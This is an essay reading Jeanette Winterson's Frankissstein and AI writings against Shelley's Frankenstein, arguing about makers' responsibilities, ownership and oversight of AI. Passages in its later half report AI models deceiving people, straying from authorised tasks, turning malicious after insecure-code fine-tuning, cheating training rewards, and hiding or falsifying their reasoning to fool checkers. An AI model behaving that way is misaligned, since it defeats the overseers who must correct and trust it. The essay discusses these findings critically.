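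Winterson's Victor makes a serious claim on his author, though the scene is funny and Gürova treats it mainly as postmodern comedy. He wants his maker to take his life back, whereas Shelley's creature asks its maker for a companion so that it can have more of a life. Winterson has also given the creation's complaint to the scientist, which supports the Kirkus report about where her interest lies.

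Mary treats her visitor much better than Victor treated his creature. Victor ran when the creature held out its hand, but Mary sits down with the man and asks him how he got out of a book. She still cannot do what he wants, because the novel is in print, and Winterson's Mary says elsewhere that "What we invent we cannot uninvent". She also cannot be sure that he really is her character. Wakefield observes that the man seems far from mad, but that the mad often have a conviction the sane lack. The man's later disappearance from the asylum does not resolve the question.

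If an AI produced a request to be switched off, its makers would be in a similar position. The AI was trained on millions of pages in which people plead, so it could produce the words whether or not it felt anything. Makers who are unsure can still take simple precautions. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic allowed two of its models to end conversations with persistently abusive users, and said it was highly uncertain whether the models had any moral status.

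The second duty, to the people a machine affects, applies even if we don't know whether machines can be conscious. Amazon's hiring program had no feelings, but the women whose CVs it marked down had a legitimate complaint about how its makers had trained it. Most of what Winterson says about education concerns this duty, and it would stand even if no machine ever became conscious. The two duties can conflict, as they did for Victor. If an AI had interests of its own, confining or retraining it to protect the public might wrong it.

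### Makers who stay

Unlike Victor, today's AI companies name their systems, train them for months and test them before release, yet some of the systems still deceive people. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shelved the planned October 2026 release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a system behaves as its makers intend. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had shown more deception and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Such failures under close supervision suggest that neglect is not the whole explanation of dangerous creations.

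Part of the answer is that the supervision worked. Victor learned what he had made when it was standing at his bedside, while OpenAI found the trouble before release and held the model back. But the case still counts against the simple version of the abandonment reading, which holds that it is enough for a maker to stay with what they made.

Winterson's better reply is that the kind of upbringing matters, as she already implies when she complains about biased data. After a language model has learned from text, its makers usually train it further by rewarding answers that score well. A model can score well by doing the task or by appearing to have done it. If the rewards are carelessly designed, the model learns to do both, and more attention of that kind would make the problem worse.

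*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) shows that a model taught one kind of bad behavior can then behave badly in unrelated situations. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant provides code with security holes and does not mention them. On a set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time, some of them recommending that AI enslave humans. The researchers repeated the training with the same code, but this time the user in each example asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Providing it was therefore honest, and the model trained on these examples did not turn malicious.

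## How Winterson uses the story to judge today's AI

In the experiment with insecure code, the code stayed the same and only the purpose behind the request changed. Winterson also worries about the purposes behind today's AI. She is less afraid of the machines than of the people who build and own them, and this fear goes back to her first reading of *Frankenstein*. She told Devers that the book frightened her because humans "seem unable to turn our ingenuity into lasting good". In *12 Bytes* she treats technology as neutral and writes, in a line Wrobel quotes, that "it is humans humans need to worry about".

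### Men, money and secrecy

Winterson objects that men build most AI. "Just like Victor Frankenstein, men are the creators," she writes, and adds, "We've read that story." Keane repeats her figure that about 80 per cent of AI engineers are men.

Shelley's novel supports the comparison better than Winterson's short remark suggests. Victor produces a child without a woman, all his teachers are men, and he destroys the only female he makes. Near the end, Walton's sailors, afraid of dying in the ice, ask him to promise to head south if the ship gets free. Victor, who is close to death, urges them to "be men, or be more than men" and go on. Walton gives in to the sailors. He is a man too, and nearly as ambitious as Victor, so Shelley does not treat recklessness as something men cannot help. Walton turns back because the people whose lives he is risking are on board and can refuse to continue.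 Victor had nobody like that at Ingolstadt. The scene suggests that women should be included because they have to live with the results, which is a stronger argument than any claim that they would be wiser makers.

She criticises the ownership of AI more sharply. She told The Irish Times that she is most troubled by "who controls it", namely "a small, secretive group of people" who release only the information they want to. She doesn't expect the benefits to reach everyone in time. ArtsJournal's *Jeanette Winterson Is Worried About AI* quotes her as saying that the technology will have changed by then and "the rich will control it completely". According to Keane, she says she admires capitalism, so she doesn't object to profit itself. But Allington's *Freewheeling Futures* quotes her as saying of Amazon, Google and Facebook: "This isn't wealth creation; it is wealth extraction." She writes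 that "the dystopian future will be a privatised future", in which she expects technology to produce "mini-fiefdoms" outside government control.

Victor fits the charge of secrecy but not the one about money. As a boy he considers wealth "an inferior object" compared with the glory of banishing disease, and nobody in Shelley's novel earns anything from the creature. Čapek's robot company fits that charge much better. In *Frankissstein*, Winterson adds a businessman, Ron Lord, who gets the idea for his sexbot company during an electric storm, under a moon "big as Bitcoin". Wrobel reads this scene as a comic version of the lightning that destroys the oak in front of young Victor.

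Winterson is scathing about sexbots in the essays as well. A sexbot never says no, so its owner always gets the outcome he wants, and she thinks this "reinforces the gender at its most oppressive and unimaginative". She objects to the trade in partners who cannot refuse, not to affection between people and machines. She looks forward to helper bots and pet bots, and thinks even a close relationship with an AI doll need not be odd. Shelley's novel has a close parallel, though Winterson does not seem to use it. The creature demands a mate from Victor, and one of Victor's reasons for destroying her is that she might reject a bargain made before she existed, which Ron Lord's sexbots cannot do.

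### Oversight and taking part

Winterson never sets out a programme of regulation, so readers have to infer her support for it from her fear of fiefdoms "free from governmental oversight and control". *Frankissstein* offers some indirect support for this inference. Victor Stein explains his secret laboratory by complaining about peer review, audits, progress reports, forms and the press, and says, "Sometimes things need to be done a little more circumspectly." Stein often speaks for ideas that Winterson likes, but here he wants the freedom from scrutiny that she fears in her essays.

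She is more definite about who should join the discussion. She wants to get it "away from the tech bros and into the mainstream", and she thinks artists have a particular part in it because their job is to imagine alternatives. She also suggests, less practically, that women form a gang of "feminista techies" and secretly reprogram the sex dolls. She says humans sometimes need to slow down, and that they should replace competition with cooperation. Allington asks how anyone would do this, beyond programming AI to be compassionate and hoping that it complies. He concludes that she has chosen to be optimistic, partly because AI is not going away.

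Keane objects on political grounds. Winterson describes how companies manipulate their users, but then says that "the evil is in our hearts". Keane finds this unconvincing because powerful states and companies such as Google and Alibaba run AI development, not "humans" in general. Blaming everyone holds none of these states or companies responsible for anything in particular. Keane also denies that technology is neutral, an argument he borrows from the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who held that print, radio and television changed the people who used them. Winterson writes that "accountability matters", but Keane says she leaves the procedures fuzzy and ignores the race to build battlefield robots.

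Keane is a little unfair to Winterson. Her accusations are specific, since she names companies and refers to a "small, secretive group" rather than to everybody, but her proposals are vague. Keane's own proposals include taxing automated machines, shorter working hours and a basic income. Most of them would share the gains from AI more fairly. Walton's sailors, however, wanted a say in whether their voyage continued, and neither writer explains how the public could get a similar say over AI.

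### Alternative intelligence

Winterson also has great hopes for AI. She expects people to share the planet with life-forms that are more intelligent than humans but "unmotivated by the greed and land-grab", the status-seeking and the violence of *Homo sapiens*. Living with them might teach humans "what sharing means". She has this in mind when she calls AI "alternative intelligence". Keane dislikes the phrase because Winterson never defines intelligence, and because humans already have many kinds of it, such as a musician's ear or a dancer's sense of timing.

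Thomas-Corr (2021), in *Jeanette Winterson’s vision of the future of AI is messianic*, found Winterson's hope for AI hard to believe. Winterson writes that "we are creating a God-figure" and predicts that AGI will resemble a Buddhist in caring nothing for possessions. Winterson, who grew up in a Pentecostal home, says she is both fascinated and horrified by the likeness between AI enthusiasts and old-time religion. Thomas-Corr thinks she still ends up preaching, and that she confuses the machine learning of the day with an AGI that might never arrive. Thomas-Corr also points out that Winterson's own examples of greedy and unethical technology firms undermine her thesis. It is hard to see why life-forms built by those firms would turn out unselfish.

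Winterson judged the power of AI better than the critics who doubted it. Thomas-Corr cited a scientist who thought AI was closer in brainpower to an earthworm than to a human. In October 2025, Keane called it "plain nonsense" to say that AI would soon discover new knowledge. A little over a year later, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. A more capable machine is not necessarily kinder, so the point about greedy makers still stands.

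Shelley's creature is a good test of this hope because it starts out with none of the vices on Winterson's list. It will not kill a lamb for food, and it weeps for the native people of America when it overhears how Europeans took their land. It wants only a companion and some wilderness to live in. Yet it murders Frankenstein's young brother, his friend and his bride. The creature was dangerous without being greedy, and there is no obvious reason why an AI could not be too.

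Winterson returned to alternative intelligence in March 2025, in a *Guardian* article about a short story by an OpenAI model. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had asked the model for a metafictional story about AI and grief and posted the result online. The story is narrated by an AI. A woman named Mila, who has lost a man called Kai, feeds it his messages so it can talk like him, and one day she stops coming. In *Can OpenAI do creative writing?*, Ingram quotes Winterson's view that machines cannot feel but can be "taught what feeling feels like". Winterson found beauty in the story's "understanding of its lack of understanding", and wrote that AI's capacity to be "other" is "just what the human race needs".

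The American novelist Lincoln Michel replied in *MFA vs. LLM*, published in his newsletter Counter Craft. He complains that Winterson gives the story's contents only one half-hearted paragraph and seems to love the idea of loving an AI story more than the story itself. He has a point, since the praise that he and Ingram quote is mostly for what the story implies about AI.

The story is also a strange example of otherness. Its narrator says it gave Mila a consoling answer "because a hundred thousand voices agreed", and those voices were human. Shelley's creature also learned from human books, but it tells its story because it wants something from Victor, while the AI narrator opens by admitting that it has instructions. Altman wrote the prompt and published the story before he knew how or when the company would release the model, a fair example of what Winterson had complained about in 2023,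 when she said that companies let the public see only what suits them.

She also hopes AI will help end fixed categories of gender. In *Frankissstein*, Stein says that the world AI makes possible "will not be a world of labels". On this point Winterson agrees with him, and in *12 Bytes* she suggests that AI could be "a portal into a value-free gender and race experience". But in the novel, Ry has redesigned his own body, as Stein thinks everyone will one day, and a drunk man rapes him for it. Ry says it is not the first time and won't be the last. Grigorovich (2025), in *Future Imperfect*, argues that the novel's transhumanism does nothing to protect people like Ry and promises them only a "more targeted and efficient method of subjugation".

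Emily McAvan, whose 2021 article in *M/C Journal* Wrobel quotes, takes a middle position. She sees "both promise and danger" in the novel, because Winterson places these new ways of remaking oneself in "a lineage of the monstrous". Of the three readings, McAvan's fits the story best. The creature's strength and hardiness don't change how people look at it. Ry is happier in the body he chose, but he has the same trouble with other people. With sexbots, AI makes the old categories cruder.

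### The blackout in Manchester

At the end of *Frankissstein*, Stein goes ahead with his plan to revive I. J. Good's brain and upload the mind. He wants to be alone, so he shuts Ry and several others in a 1950s pub inside the bunker and activates the flood barrier, and water starts coming in. The experiment blacks out all of Manchester, as he had warned it would, and wipes millions of gigabytes of data. When Ry and Polly D. go back into the tunnels, the bunker is still there but Stein and the laboratory are gone, and nobody learns whether Good woke up.

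Victor Frankenstein runs away from his creature but knows that it is alive, whereas Stein leaves nothing behind for anyone to examine. Stein isn't greedy. He wants his old teacher back and an end to death, and no hostile machine attacks the city. The damage comes from his secret experiment. He knew the harm it would do, and other people suffered it. This supports what Winterson writes about oversight, but it fits less well with the idea that technology goes wrong because people are wicked.

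Winterson is unsure about the machines too. In *12 Bytes* she allows that AGI could turn into a "sci-fi dystopia". It might work with people or control them, and it might keep them as pets or fence them off like the dinosaurs in *Jurassic Park*. Her solution is for humans to merge with AI, so that there would be no "us" and "it" and therefore no outside enemy. Merging would not help anyone who declined it, or anyone alive before it became possible.

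In 2023 she told The Irish Times that people should use AI while they still control it, since nobody knows how long that will last. This remark is hard to reconcile with her other views. If humans were the only danger, it would be good news if an AI, especially one without greed, escaped the control of a small group of greedy men. By treating the loss of control as a deadline, she concedes that AI itself might be dangerous.

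### Dangerous makers and dangerous systems

Many people who build AI now have that second fear. Mills, writing for Axios in November 2026, spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely. The models have been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

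The reasons they give have little to do with anyone's character. More capable models are better at cheating to get the rewards used in their training. Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but sources told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hide this reasoning or falsify it to satisfy the people checking it. One researcher said that models smarter than humans "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". A company with as many women as men, good intentions and no shareholders would face the same problem if it used the same methods.

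Winterson's view remains plausible despite this, because employees also told Mills they fear that executives will choose profits over safety. A system that nobody can reliably control is more dangerous when its owners have a reason to hurry. Her account of the makers helps explain why a company might keep training such a system, but not why the system is hard to control.

The two views lead to different advice. Winterson would have the makers accept oversight, bring in women and artists, take more care over what their machines learn, and then carry on, because she wants the new life-forms to arrive. The most worried employees would have them stop, whoever is involved. Others would keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell the public only particular uses, such as those in science or business. Winterson would see that as close to the worst outcome, because a small, secretive group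 would have the most powerful AI in the world to itself. It might not make the models safe, either. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. Releasing the models to everyone would weaken the group's hold, but it would also spread a system that its own makers cannot control.

In Shelley's novel, both Victor and Walton decide to stop. Victor destroys the creature's mate alone and in secret, and Clerval and Elizabeth die as a result without knowing what he decided. Walton turns his ship round because his crew insist on it. An AI company that secretly shelved a model would be acting like Victor, even if it was right to shelve it. Winterson's demand for outside scrutiny and the employees' demand for a halt are compatible only if people outside the companies can call for the halt and check that it has happened. Altman has publicly praised a proposal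 by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development. If the companies set and police those limits themselves, control will stay with the people Winterson distrusts.
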